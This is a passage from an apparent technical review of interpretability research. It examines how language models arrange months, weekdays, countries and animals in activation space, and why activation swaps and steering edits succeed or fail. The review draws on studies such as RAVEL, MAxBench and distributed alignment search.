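Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J uses the helix to add. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. On each circle, adding numbers means adding angles. On the period-10 circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288, which add up to 540 degrees. That is one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

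These edits rewrote nine coordinates at once and were made on numbers written as digits. The edit that failed in all 48 trials with number words swapped two word directions, so the results are compatible.

### How often subspace swaps succeed

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) measured swap success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. They used distributed alignment search rather than fitting a circle. This method adjusts a subspace until copying its contents from one prompt to another changes the answer as intended. For example, the base prompt asks which month is two months after April, and the other prompt asks which is six months after October. If the copy transfers only the month, the model should answer December, two months after October.

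With eight dimensions, swaps of the input month or weekday succeeded more than 95% of the time. These swaps edited the last token just before the part of layer 18 that combines the month with the number of months to add. When the edit came right after that step, success for months was about 80 percentage points lower, because the model had already started to compute the answer.

The equivalent swap for ordinary addition, with 16 dimensions, succeeded only about 60% of the time at the same point. The comparison is not quite fair, because each number in the addition problems has 100 possible values and there are only 12 months. Still, it shows that the same kind of edit in the same model can have very different results for two ordered categories, even when both have well-known shapes.

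The search optimizes the subspace for successful swaps, so the 95% result shows that eight dimensions are enough, but not that a month circle makes the swaps work. Feucht and colleagues found no circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18. They concluded that Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14.

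The rotation from March to July may therefore describe the month's own token well but describe poorly how Llama computes the answer. Llama does the addition with the number circles, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than with a circle of twelve months. A similar mechanism in Mistral would also fit its tendency to answer one month too early.

Feucht and colleagues then steered the sum directly by rotating directions they had learned only from addition problems. Yudin (2026) independently repeated this in *Algorithms in a real LLM*. The model gave the intended answer 60% of the time for addition (4% by chance), 55% for weekdays (14% by chance) and 65% for months (8% by chance).

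Yudin also found that these rates depend heavily on the strength of the edit. In a separate series of tests, halving the strength that Feucht and colleagues had used raised success from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months. Applying the original strength at five layers instead of one lowered success to 6% for weekdays and 0% for months. An edit that follows the right circles can still fail if it pushes the activation far beyond its usual range.

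### Why an edit in the plane can be enough

Replacing the part of an activation that lies in a single plane can fully change the result of a calculation, even though the plane covers only two of the space's thousands of dimensions. This could happen if a circuit, a set of components that work together on one task, handles month arithmetic and takes its input only from the month plane.

1. Split the activation at the month token into the part p that lies in the plane and the rest, w.
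2. The circuit begins by taking dot products between the activation and its input weights. Because these weights all lie in the plane, their dot products with w are zero, and the circuit's input depends only on p.
3. Replace March's p with July's. The circuit now receives the same input as it would from a prompt about July, so it computes the answer for July.
4. Another circuit has input weights at right angles to the plane. Its input comes entirely from w, which has not changed, so neither does its output.

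Models also rescale each activation by its length before a layer uses it, but a rotation leaves the length unchanged.

Because of step 4, the edit can leave other information at the token intact, such as the tone of the sentence, but it may also leave some facts about the month unchanged. The ring could plausibly determine the season, since "winter" lies between December and January. The number of days in a month does not vary smoothly around the year, so a model may well store it elsewhere. After a plane swap from March to April, the model could then still answer 31, the number for March, when asked how many days the month has.

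Experiments by Gupta and colleagues support this separation for weekdays. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined a weekday with a clock time, and found that 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the activation up to halfway toward the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

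### Following the curve between two members

A different kind of edit moves the activation gradually from one member to another. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations for each answer in Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in *MAXBENCH* that such curve-fitting methods currently work only for ordered categories.

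Besides the jumps in the model's answers along straight lines, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities were from those the model gives naturally, and summed this distance over the whole path. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Category | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

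They also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a continuous quantity, the mean of a distribution that a model has inferred. Straight-line edits pushed the outputs far from the intended distribution, while edits along the curve kept them much closer to it.

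A circle explains some of the jumps. Yudin moved Llama's activation in a straight line from Monday to Friday, and halfway along the model answered Sunday. On an ideal weekday circle, the shorter way from Monday to Friday goes through the weekend, so the midpoint of the line is on the side of Saturday and Sunday, 0.22 radii from the center.

A complete swap, however, gives the same result along the curve as along the straight line, because both start at the source's average and end at the target's. The table shows that curves help when a researcher wants something in between, but not that they make swaps more successful.

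The choice of layer also matters. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, close to the output, and grouped activations by the correct answer rather than by the day named in the question. Gupta and colleagues instead moved the activation around the weekday curve at layer 2, before most of the model's computation. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed rapidly between one weekday and the next. They describe the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

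They also looked for inputs whose activations might fall between days on the ring. When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, the activation stayed near one day's direction and moved toward the center, rather than to a point between the two days on the ring. It moved toward the center by 21 to 27% when the days were equally likely. The step-like response partly reflects changes in the scores of the weekday names themselves, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those names.

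Separate states mostly make swaps easier. A swap needs a point for each member but no meaningful path between them, and it can land slightly off the target point without changing the answer. The same stability may explain why weak swaps leave the original answer in place rather than producing an intermediate month.

In ordinary text, the preceding words shift the whole ring. Gupta and colleagues found that, in excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were typically 0.65 radii from their average, while adjacent weekdays were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of this spread came from shifts that moved all seven days together, and subtracting them reduced it to 0.23 radii. An edit that adds the difference between two weekdays' averages preserves the shift, but one that moves the activation to a fixed point on the ring discards it. The fixed-point method may therefore work better on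 uniform test questions than on varied text.

### Why text produces these shapes

The shapes seem to come from the statistics of language. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, so March and May appear together as often as October and December. The researchers prove that this symmetry determines the shape in word-embedding models, which represent each word as a vector based on the words it appears with. Their predictions also match the shapes in large language models.

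A simplified version of the mathematics shows where the circle comes from. It starts with a 12-by-12 table of how strongly each pair of months is associated. If the strength depends only on the interval between the months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns (eigenvectors) of any such symmetric table are waves that repeat a whole number of times around the year.

If the association between months falls off smoothly with their distance in the calendar, the strongest pattern in the table of associations, apart from a constant, is the slowest wave, which completes one cycle per year. A model that compresses the table into two dimensions keeps the cosine and sine forms of this wave. It gives month j the coordinates (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)), so the months lie on a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve.

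The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They show that the circle is this robust when a hidden variable governs the statistics. For months, that variable could be the time of year. Words such as "snow" and "harvest" would then still indicate which months are close together.

Activations can also form a simple shape when the words have no natural order, because the prompt can supply one. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and showed the model long walks between neighboring squares. The activations took on the layout of the grid, and edits along a surface fitted to them could move the model's position horizontally without changing it vertically.

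### Swapping the shift instead of the month

In "four months after March", a researcher could change the four instead of March. The simplest evidence that a model's internal vectors for such numbers form a shape comes from very small models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that learned to infer a number k from examples such as "5, 9" and "3, 7" and add it to a new number. The internal vectors for different values of k lay almost perfectly on a line, which accounted for over 99.9% of their variation. Moving a vector along this line from the smallest k to the largest made the model add the values in between.

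In the same work, another small model learned to continue points around a circle whose radius it had to infer. Its vectors for different radii lay close to a smooth curve in two dimensions, and moving from one vector to another changed the radius of the output. Each model was trained on only one task, so it is unclear whether a general language model would arrange such numbers as neatly.

Shifting a month by twelve leaves it unchanged, so if a language model represented "shift by k months" as a position on a ring, the vectors for the twelve shifts should form a circle. In Llama-3.2-3B they did not, with either of two methods of extracting them from example prompts. The vectors were clearly different from one another, but a component shared by all twelve made up 80 to 95% of each. One possible reason is that some shifts, such as one month, appear in text far more often than others, such as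 seven, so the shifts lack the symmetry that produces the circle of months.

The same experiment showed that average accuracy, a common check, can improve even when an edit performs the wrong operation. Vectors from prompts that used only September to December made the model name a neighboring month about 95% of the time, whatever the intended shift. They still raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%, because a neighboring month is sometimes the right answer.

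Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 for a single representation of "next" that would apply both to familiar lists, such as weekdays and letters, and to positions in made-up sequences. They found none for "next" or "previous", although they did find stable representations of relations such as "antonym". Even if a model represents months in a ring, it may not have a general vector for moving one step along a list.

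### When a two-vector exchange leaves the shape

A plane edit works because it writes the target's position into the plane that the circuit uses. Gurnee and colleagues' coordinate swap instead relies on two word directions, which may not lie in that plane.

If they do lie in it, at the angles of their months and with equal lengths, the exchange works perfectly. Exchanging the coordinates of two equally long vectors reflects one onto the other, so March lands exactly on July, as it would after a rotation.

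Now suppose that only half of each direction's squared length lies in the plane, that the other half points in a separate direction for each word, and that the activation contains none of these separate directions. At strength 1, the exchange then moves the activation d²/(d² + 2) of the way from source to target within the plane, where d is the distance between the two months in radii. At strength 2, it moves the activation twice as far.

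| Swap | Distance d | Fraction at strength 1 | Nearest month | Fraction at strength 2 | Nearest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | 0.52 | 0.12 | March | 0.24 | March |
| March to July | 1.73 | 0.60 | June | 1.20 | July |
| March to September | 2.00 | 0.67 | September | 1.33 | September |

The closer two months are on the circle, the more their in-plane parts cancel when the exchange subtracts one direction from the other. Most of the edit then goes into the separate directions, which the circuit doesn't use. In this example, the shared shape makes neighboring months the hardest to swap, even though an edit within the plane would swap all three pairs equally well.

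The one-half share is only an assumption for the example, and the true share for J-lens vectors could differ. Sorting the month trials of the four-category experiment by the distance between the two months would test this. If swaps between neighboring months fail more often than those between opposite months, the word directions probably extend well outside the plane.

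## How countries and animals are arranged, and whether near-orthogonal directions hinder a swap

A model may represent each country with its own direction instead of placing countries along a curve. This would make a subspace swap hard, because the swap has to fit the whole category into a few dimensions and each country would add a new one. A coordinate swap avoids this problem because it involves only two members of the category.

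### Members at equal distances

In a simple picture of an unordered category such as countries, each country's activation contains a shared component that marks it as a country and a component along a direction unique to that country. If these unique directions are at right angles to each other and the components along them are equally long, all countries are equally far apart.

Points that are all the same distance from each other form a simplex. Three of them make an equilateral triangle, four make a regular tetrahedron, and each further point needs one more dimension. A simplex is the simplest kind of polytope, which is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed polytopes as the shape of categorical concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

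The common component can make the members' activations much more similar than their individual directions are. If it accounts for 60% of each activation's squared length, any two countries have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the average of all K members removes the common component and leaves a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) between any two. That is −0.02 for 50 members but −0.33 for four, so only members of a large category end up close to orthogonal.

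Real categories are probably less regular. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* hints at this for animals. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the J-lens already ranked "whale", "fish" and "ocean" highly. Either the activations for shark and whale have something in common, or the J-lens vectors of the two words overlap. After the model had read eight animals, animal words in general dominated the readout, as expected if the animals share a component.

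### How many dimensions a category fills

If K members lie on K axes at right angles, each one unit from the origin, subtracting their average leaves vectors that add up to zero and span K − 1 dimensions. The arrangement treats all members alike, so the variation is the same in every direction within that space. The best d-dimensional subspace therefore captures d/(K − 1) of the variation. By contrast, members arranged in a perfect circle, as months might be, need only two dimensions for any K.

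| Arrangement | Dimensions filled | Share in the best 2 | Share in the best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months on a perfect circle | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 equidistant members | 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 12 equidistant members | 11 | 18% | 45% |
| 30 equidistant members | 29 | 7% | 17% |
| 50 equidistant members | 49 | 4% | 10% |

These shares also determine how far a subspace swap moves the activation. Averaged over all pairs, a swap covers a fraction of the distance from source to target equal to the subspace's share of the variation. With 50 equidistant animals and five dimensions, an average swap covers 10% of the distance. The activation ends up nearer to the target than to the source only if the swap covers more than half the distance, which takes 25 dimensions on average.

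A researcher could instead use the five dimensions for six of the animals. All 15 pairs among those six would then swap completely, but each of the other 1,210 pairs among the 50 animals would swap at most 42% of the way. Low-dimensional subspace swaps therefore work better for months than for a large unordered category.

However, the advantage depends on how many members a category has. Even if the seven weekdays were equidistant rather than arranged in a ring, five dimensions would capture 83% of the variation among them, so a successful five-dimensional weekday swap is weak evidence for a ring. A five-dimensional subspace fitted to four countries, the number in the four-category experiment, would capture all the variation among them. A fair comparison of months and countries would use twelve of each.

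When the items in a category form groups, a few dimensions capture more of the variation among their activations, but swapping those dimensions doesn't necessarily work better. For example, if 30 countries are split evenly among six continents, and each activation has a continent component as long as its individual one, the best five dimensions hold 56% of the variation, compared with 17% without the continent component. The increase comes from differences between continents, which don't distinguish countries on the same continent.

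In this example, a five-dimensional swap from France to China covers 60% of the distance. It replaces the European component with the Asian one, but the activation ends up equally close to all five Asian countries. The activation keeps four-fifths of France's individual component and gains only one-fifth of China's. The model would probably answer "Asia" if asked about the continent, but might still answer "Paris" if asked about the capital. A five-dimensional swap from France to Germany would have no effect.

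Months do not fit perfectly into two dimensions either. *The Geometry of Concept Families in Language Model Residual Streams*, a blog post, derived a direction for each month in Qwen3-13B from about 20 pairs of prompts, one with the month and one without. In the middle layers, the months formed something closer to an ellipse than a circle, which would still fit in a plane. But from about layer 25 of 40, the arrangement became more complex, and a plane probably loses information there.

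The post also reports that the four compass directions form a square at some layers. The four points could lie on a circle or all be equidistant from each other, because a regular tetrahedron also looks like a square from the right angle. Distinguishing the two arrangements requires knowing how much of the variation lies outside the plotted plane.

### Why two directions are enough for a coordinate swap

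A coordinate swap between two animals uses two directions whether the category has four members or 400, so the dimension count does not apply to it. The common component does not hinder the swap either, as a short calculation shows.

Let m be the common direction of all countries, and let u_s and u_t be the individual directions of source and target. All three have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose that the J-lens vectors mix the two kinds of direction in the same proportions:

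v_s = βm + γu_s and v_t = βm + γu_t, with β² + γ² = 1.

The activation for the source is h = Am + Bu_s.

1. The swap moves the activation by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). The common part cancels in the subtraction, which leaves v_t − v_s = γ(u_t − u_s).
2. The readings of the two vectors differ by h · (v_s − v_t) = Bγ.
3. To get the difference between the coordinates, divide by 1 minus the cosine of the two vectors. The cosine is β², so the divisor is γ² and the result is c_s − c_t = B/γ.
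4. The change is therefore (B/γ) × γ(u_t − u_s) = B(u_t − u_s), and the edited activation is Am + Bu_t.

This is exactly the activation for the target. The result does not depend on β, so the swap works equally well whether the two J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal or have a cosine of 0.9, as long as they overlap only through the common component.

A swap does not depend on near-orthogonal directions, but they limit how much it changes the readings for other members of the category. If Germany's individual direction is orthogonal to those of France and China, swapping France for China leaves the reading for Germany unchanged. If Germany's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with France's and 0 with China's, the swap also lowers the reading for Germany. When the members lie on a ring, as months do, a swap from March to July lowers the reading for April considerably, which is correct because April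 is far from July.

Real word directions will not match the activation this closely. The earlier example with months assumed that half of each word direction's squared length lay outside the plane of the ring. A swap at strength 1 then covered 46% of the distance on average, but only 12% for neighboring months. Under the same assumption, a swap between members with orthogonal directions covers 50% of the distance for every pair, and doubling the strength raises this to 100%. At strength 1, the average is only slightly higher than for months, but no pair is as hard to swap as two neighboring months.

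None of this explains why country swaps nearly always worked and animal swaps rarely did. If both categories were simplexes, the same two-direction edit should work about equally well on both. Either animals are arranged differently, perhaps with more overlap between similar species, or something other than the arrangement causes the difference.

### Steering toward a whole category

Appapogu and colleagues used their benchmark, MAxBench, to compare ordered and unordered categories in the same models. It measures how well a researcher can steer a model toward a category, such as making it mention animals, but not whether one named animal can replace another. We can therefore learn more from its scores about how categories are arranged than about swaps.

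The benchmark covers two ordered categories, days and years, and four unordered ones, animals, countries, vehicles and plants. For each member, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with its name, such as a sentence about the Great Pyramid that ends with "Egypt". Appapogu and colleagues removed the name and recorded the activation at the last remaining token, where the model is about to produce the name. They then applied ten methods, ranging from single directions to fitted curves, to find the part of the activation space that belongs to the category.

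To test the result, they drew random points from that part of the space and blended them into the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. Each test used five questions and 30 points per question. Another language model rated each of the 150 answers from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the category, whether it was fluent and whether it followed the instruction. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measured how varied the category members mentioned were. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so a low score on any one of them pulls it down.

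The researchers repeated this with incomplete data. For the unordered categories, they left out an entire group, such as all birds, in five of the ten repetitions, and individual members of every group in the other five. For days and years, they left out individual values.

The table shows the results for one of the best methods, which averages the activations for each member of a category and keeps the main directions in which these averages differ. Appapogu and colleagues tabulated days separately but included the other categories only in plots and in the overall average. The last column gives the implied average for the other five categories, assuming all six count equally in the overall average.

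| Model | Days | All six categories | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.81 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.76 | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.81 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.71 | 1.26 | 1.17 |

Days scored higher in all four models. But the other five categories include years, which are also ordered, so this doesn't cleanly compare ordered with unordered categories. The scoring also favors days. An even mix of all seven days gets the full 2 points for variety, while an even mix of the 30 animals in the data gets only about 1.6, because the score for animals allows for many more possible members. With perfect scores on everything else, the total for animals would be 1.88 instead of 2.

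That is too little to explain the gap in Llama. The average score for mentioning the category at all was 0.94 in Llama, but days must have scored at least 1.4 on this measure to reach a total of 1.81. The variety score therefore doesn't fully explain why steering toward days was easier in Llama than steering toward an average category.

The sentences may also have differed in how well they elicited the intended word. Llama's most likely next word was correct in 93% of the sentences about days and 89% of those about countries, but only 69% of those about animals. In every model, the activations for animals thus represented the intended member less reliably than those for countries.

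If the high scores came from a ring, following the ring should raise them. The researchers also fitted a curve through the averages for all seven days of the week. The curve scored 0.09 points higher than the best flat subspace in Gemma-3-27B and 0.01 higher in Qwen, but 0.10 lower in Llama.

The scores for animals and countries were fairly stable between one and 16 dimensions. Going by the dimension count, they should have improved greatly, since 16 dimensions hold 55% of the variation among 30 equidistant members and one dimension holds only 3%. A swap requires most of the directions that distinguish a category's members, but steering toward the category apparently does not, which is another reason not to read the scores as swap rates.

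Much of the success came from the common component. Subspaces centered on the category's average did better than subspaces centered on zero in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered in every direction around the average scored 1.39, not far below the 1.59 for the fitted directions. In the other three models, they scored between 0.31 and 0.63, so the average alone was not enough. A coordinate swap leaves the common component in place, so there is no need to find it.

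Steered answers also mentioned animals and countries that were absent from the data. With the method in the table, they mentioned 72 such animals in Gemma-3-1B and between 25 and 35 in the other models, and between 12 and 36 such countries. In a perfect simplex, each new member would add a direction that the fitted subspace lacks. However, these counts do not rule out a simplex, because the common component could still lead the model to name any animal.

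One control used unrelated nouns, such as "king", "bus" and "bread", which should share no small subspace. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama, these nouns scored low and improved with more dimensions, as expected. But in Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods in Qwen, some real categories scored lower than the unrelated nouns, so the fitted subspaces may not describe the categories well in those models. Asking the model to talk about the category also beat every method on average in the three larger models.

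### Training for more orthogonal directions

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, expected swaps to work better when a model's directions are more orthogonal. If near-orthogonal directions hindered swaps, they should work worse. The paper proves an upper bound on the unwanted effects of changing one direction's coefficient by δ. The part of the bound due to the edit grows with δ² times the sum of the squared cosines between that direction and all the others, so it shrinks as the directions become more orthogonal.

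They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B by inserting a sparse autoencoder halfway through its 26 layers, so all information had to pass through a dictionary of 65,536 directions. They trained the dictionary with a penalty on overlap between directions, froze it, and then trained the model to work with it on math problems. They compared three strengths of the penalty with no penalty.

The directions outnumber the 2,304 dimensions of the space, so they cannot all be exactly orthogonal. Even in the best case, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.02. The overlap was largest without a penalty, which suggests that training alone does not make directions as orthogonal as possible.

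To swap one word for another, Miller and colleagues turned off the first word's direction wherever it was active and added the second word's direction, multiplied by a coefficient they call the insertion value. A swap succeeded if the new word appeared in the model's written solution. With first names and an insertion value of 200, swaps succeeded in 74.9% of 3,960 trials under the strictest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. The success rate for names also rose with the penalty in a second model, Llama 3.2 1B.

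Results for animals (dog, rabbit, bear, goat and horse) and places were mixed. The places were everyday ones such as a park or a library, not countries.

| Insertion value | Animals, strictest penalty | Animals, no penalty | Places, strictest penalty | Places, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.7% | 65.3% | 22.9% | 42.1% |
| 50 | 91.2% | 92.2% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| 200 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
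| 500 | 67.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 65.7% |

At an insertion value of 200, the differences are small, with nine more successes in 320 trials for animals and five fewer in 140 trials for places. At 10, the strictest penalty clearly did worse on both. The old animal also remained in 34% of the solutions under that penalty, compared with 15% without it, so swaps between more orthogonal directions seem to need a higher insertion value. At 500, the penalty improved results for animals but worsened them for places.

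Miller and colleagues attribute the low rates for places to the math problems, whose solutions often don't need to repeat where the story happens. They also measured how much of the original solution remained after a swap at an insertion value of 200. For animals, the strictest penalty raised the share of words that stayed in the same order from 76% to 82%. For places, the share was about 90% either way.

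The experiment gives no sign that orthogonality generally prevents swaps, since 93% of animal swaps still succeeded under the strictest penalty. It also doesn't show that more orthogonality always helps, because the strictest penalty changed both the angles and the number of directions used, which was only about two-thirds of the number used without a penalty. The swapped word never affected the answer to the math problem, and writing "goat" instead of "dog" is an easier test than giving the correct number of legs for a spider or an ant. Miller and colleagues did not try months or numbers.

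### Blending two countries

If countries are separate points with nothing between them, a model given a mixture of two should treat it as one or the other. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending countries at the input, where each word is still a single vector. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a weighted average of the vectors for two countries. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and gradually changed the mixture from all of one country to all of the other.

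At every layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between its positions for the two unmixed countries, with 0 for one and 1 for the other. In the early layers, the position followed the mixture roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed near one end until the mixture passed a threshold, then switched sharply to the other. Even at the most ambiguous mixtures, the activations for different sentences mostly fell near one country or the other.

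The measurement also makes it unlikely that the model turned a blend of France and China into a third country, such as India. If all countries are equally far apart, any third country projects onto the middle of the line, at 0.5. Many values would then have been near 0.5, but from the middle layers on, they were near the ends of the line.

The J-lens showed a similar change. After the first few layers, it ranked an unmixed country highly, but it ranked neither country in an even mixture highly until about the 38% mark. The sharp switch appeared somewhat earlier within the plane of the two countries' J-lens vectors than in the whole activation.

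This behavior could help a country swap. If an edit in the early layers moves the activation just past the threshold, later layers may complete the move to the target. An edit that stops just short of the threshold would have no visible effect, like the failed swaps that left the original answer in place. However, the experiment blended input vectors, and an edit in the middle layers may come too late for the model to resolve the mixture in the same way.

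Gurnee and colleagues blended only countries, so it is unclear whether a sharp choice is typical of unordered categories. Gupta and colleagues found similar steps for weekdays, but in a different model and with a different kind of edit. Blending March and July in the same sentences would be a more direct test. A model that relied on the angle would pass through May as the mixture changed, while one that treated months as separate states would switch directly from March to July.

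## How the many facts attached to an entity can limit a swap

Country swaps nearly always worked, while animal swaps rarely did. The arrangement of each category's members does not explain this difference, but the other information in the activation might. Partway through the model, the activation at "France" may hold the country's identity along with Paris, the euro, French and Europe. If a swap replaces France's identity with China's but leaves those facts in place, the model may still give "Paris" as the capital.

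### From a name to its facts

Interpretability researchers often describe factual recall in three steps:

1. Early layers work out which entity the name refers to. If the name has several tokens, attention brings them together at the last one.
2. The following layers act like a database. They add many facts about the entity to the residual stream at the same position, such as a country's capital, currency, language and continent.
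3. At a later position, usually the end of the prompt, attention copies over the fact that the question requires, and the model gives it as the answer.

Step 2 covers many facts because information moves only forward through the text. In "France is on the continent of", the word "continent" comes after "France", so nothing at the "France" position indicates which fact the model will need. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before "France", so the model could retrieve only the capital.

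A swap's effect therefore depends on its timing. If it replaces France with China before step 2, the model retrieves China's facts and every answer changes. If it comes after step 2, the model has already retrieved France's facts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens shows little meaningful content in roughly the first third of the layers, so swaps along J-lens vectors may take effect only after the model has retrieved many of the facts.

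The failed swaps in the four-category experiment usually left the original answer in place. Late swaps would have this effect, but so would swaps that are too weak.

### Replacing a country and changing one fact

A researcher can replace an entire entity, which should change every fact about it, or change only one fact. The table shows what should happen in each case.

| Question about France | Original answer | France replaced with China | Only the language changed |
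|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Paris | Beijing | Paris |
| Currency | euro | yuan | euro |
| Language | French | Chinese | Chinese |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Europe |

The four-category experiment replaced whole countries, whereas research on attribute entanglement is mostly about changing one fact about an entity. Entanglement makes that hard, but it may make replacing a whole country easier.

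To see why, suppose the activation at "France" is the sum of four vectors of length 1, one each for its capital, currency, language and continent. A share ρ of each vector's squared length lies along a direction common to all French facts, and the rest lies along a direction unique to that fact. China's facts have the same structure, and all these directions are at right angles to one another. To name the capital, the model takes the dot products of the activation with the Paris and Beijing vectors and picks the capital with the larger one.

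A country swap exchanges France's common direction for China's. The reading for Paris falls to 1 − ρ, the part that comes from Paris's unique direction. The reading for Beijing rises to 4ρ, because all four facts contributed to the common direction. The swap therefore succeeds if 4ρ is greater than 1 − ρ, which means ρ must be above 1/5.

To change only the capital, a researcher would replace the Paris vector with the Beijing vector. Beijing then has a reading of 1, but the other three French facts still give Paris a reading of 3ρ. This edit succeeds only if ρ is below 1/3.

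| Common share ρ | Country swap: Paris and Beijing | Answer | Capital alone: Paris and Beijing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.4 | Paris | 0.3 and 1 | Beijing |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 1 | Beijing | 0.75 and 1 | Beijing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | Beijing | 1.5 and 1 | Paris |

With N facts instead of four, the two limits are 1/(N + 1) and 1/(N − 1). As N grows, replacing the country becomes easier and changing one fact becomes harder. Doubling the strength of the country swap also helps. At ρ = 0.1, the doubled swap gives readings of 0.5 for Paris and 0.8 for Beijing, so the answer changes to Beijing.

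In this example, leftover facts prevent a country swap only if they overlap too little with the direction that the swap changes. If leftover facts explain the failed swaps, the model must store those facts largely apart from the entity's identity, which is nearly the opposite of entanglement.

### How researchers measure entanglement

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for changing one fact about an entity at a time. Its main examples are cities, so country is one of the six attributes, along with language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. The benchmark also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

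In a typical test, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the second prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher copies only the part of Tokyo's activation that supposedly holds the continent into Paris's, and the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same edit to "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

The Cause score is the share of tests in which the edited attribute takes its new value. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share of tests on the other attributes in which the old answer remains. The overall score is their average:

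Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

An edit that does nothing has a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score near 100%, so it scores about 50% overall. An edit that perfectly replaces the whole city also scores about 50%, because it changes every attribute. Only scores clearly above 50% show that a method can separate one attribute from the others.

The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method used to find the eight-dimensional month subspace, trains a subspace only to change the intended attribute. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes unchanged.

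| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Even the best method was far from separating the attributes completely. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score but lowered the Iso score, as one would expect if the attributes overlap.

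Some pairs of attributes were harder to separate than others. Copying the continent subspace found by DAS also changed the timezone in 62% of tests. MDAS greatly reduced most of these side effects, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that Huang and colleagues trained on labeled examples, but language and continent could be separated.

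These links may reflect the world more than any limit on how a model stores facts. A city's country largely determines its language, so representing a Japanese city where people speak French would be of little use to a model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) similarly argues that country and continent share so much information that a model would not naturally keep them in separate subspaces.

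Countries were also difficult in *MIB* (2025), a later and broader benchmark that includes RAVEL's cities. Country was the hardest attribute to isolate in Gemma 2 2B. Copying the whole activation did not isolate it, but DAS did in the middle layers.

A low score can also reflect a limited search for where the model stores an attribute. Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of the name, although a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. *HyperDAS* (2025) aims to automate the search over layers and tokens. DAS and MDAS also look only for linear subspaces, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods on MIB's tests of this type. But a newer method, from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), scored below DAS in all six comparisons on RAVEL's cities.

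### A closer look at the language of a city

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used MDAS on Llama-3.1-8B to find a subspace that would change a city's language but not its country, continent, timezone or coordinates, and examined where it works and where it fails. They trained with five pairs of prompts about language for every pair about the other attributes. The most promising location was layer 14, at the last token of the city's name, but even there the edits had the intended effect in only 14.3% of tests on held-out data.

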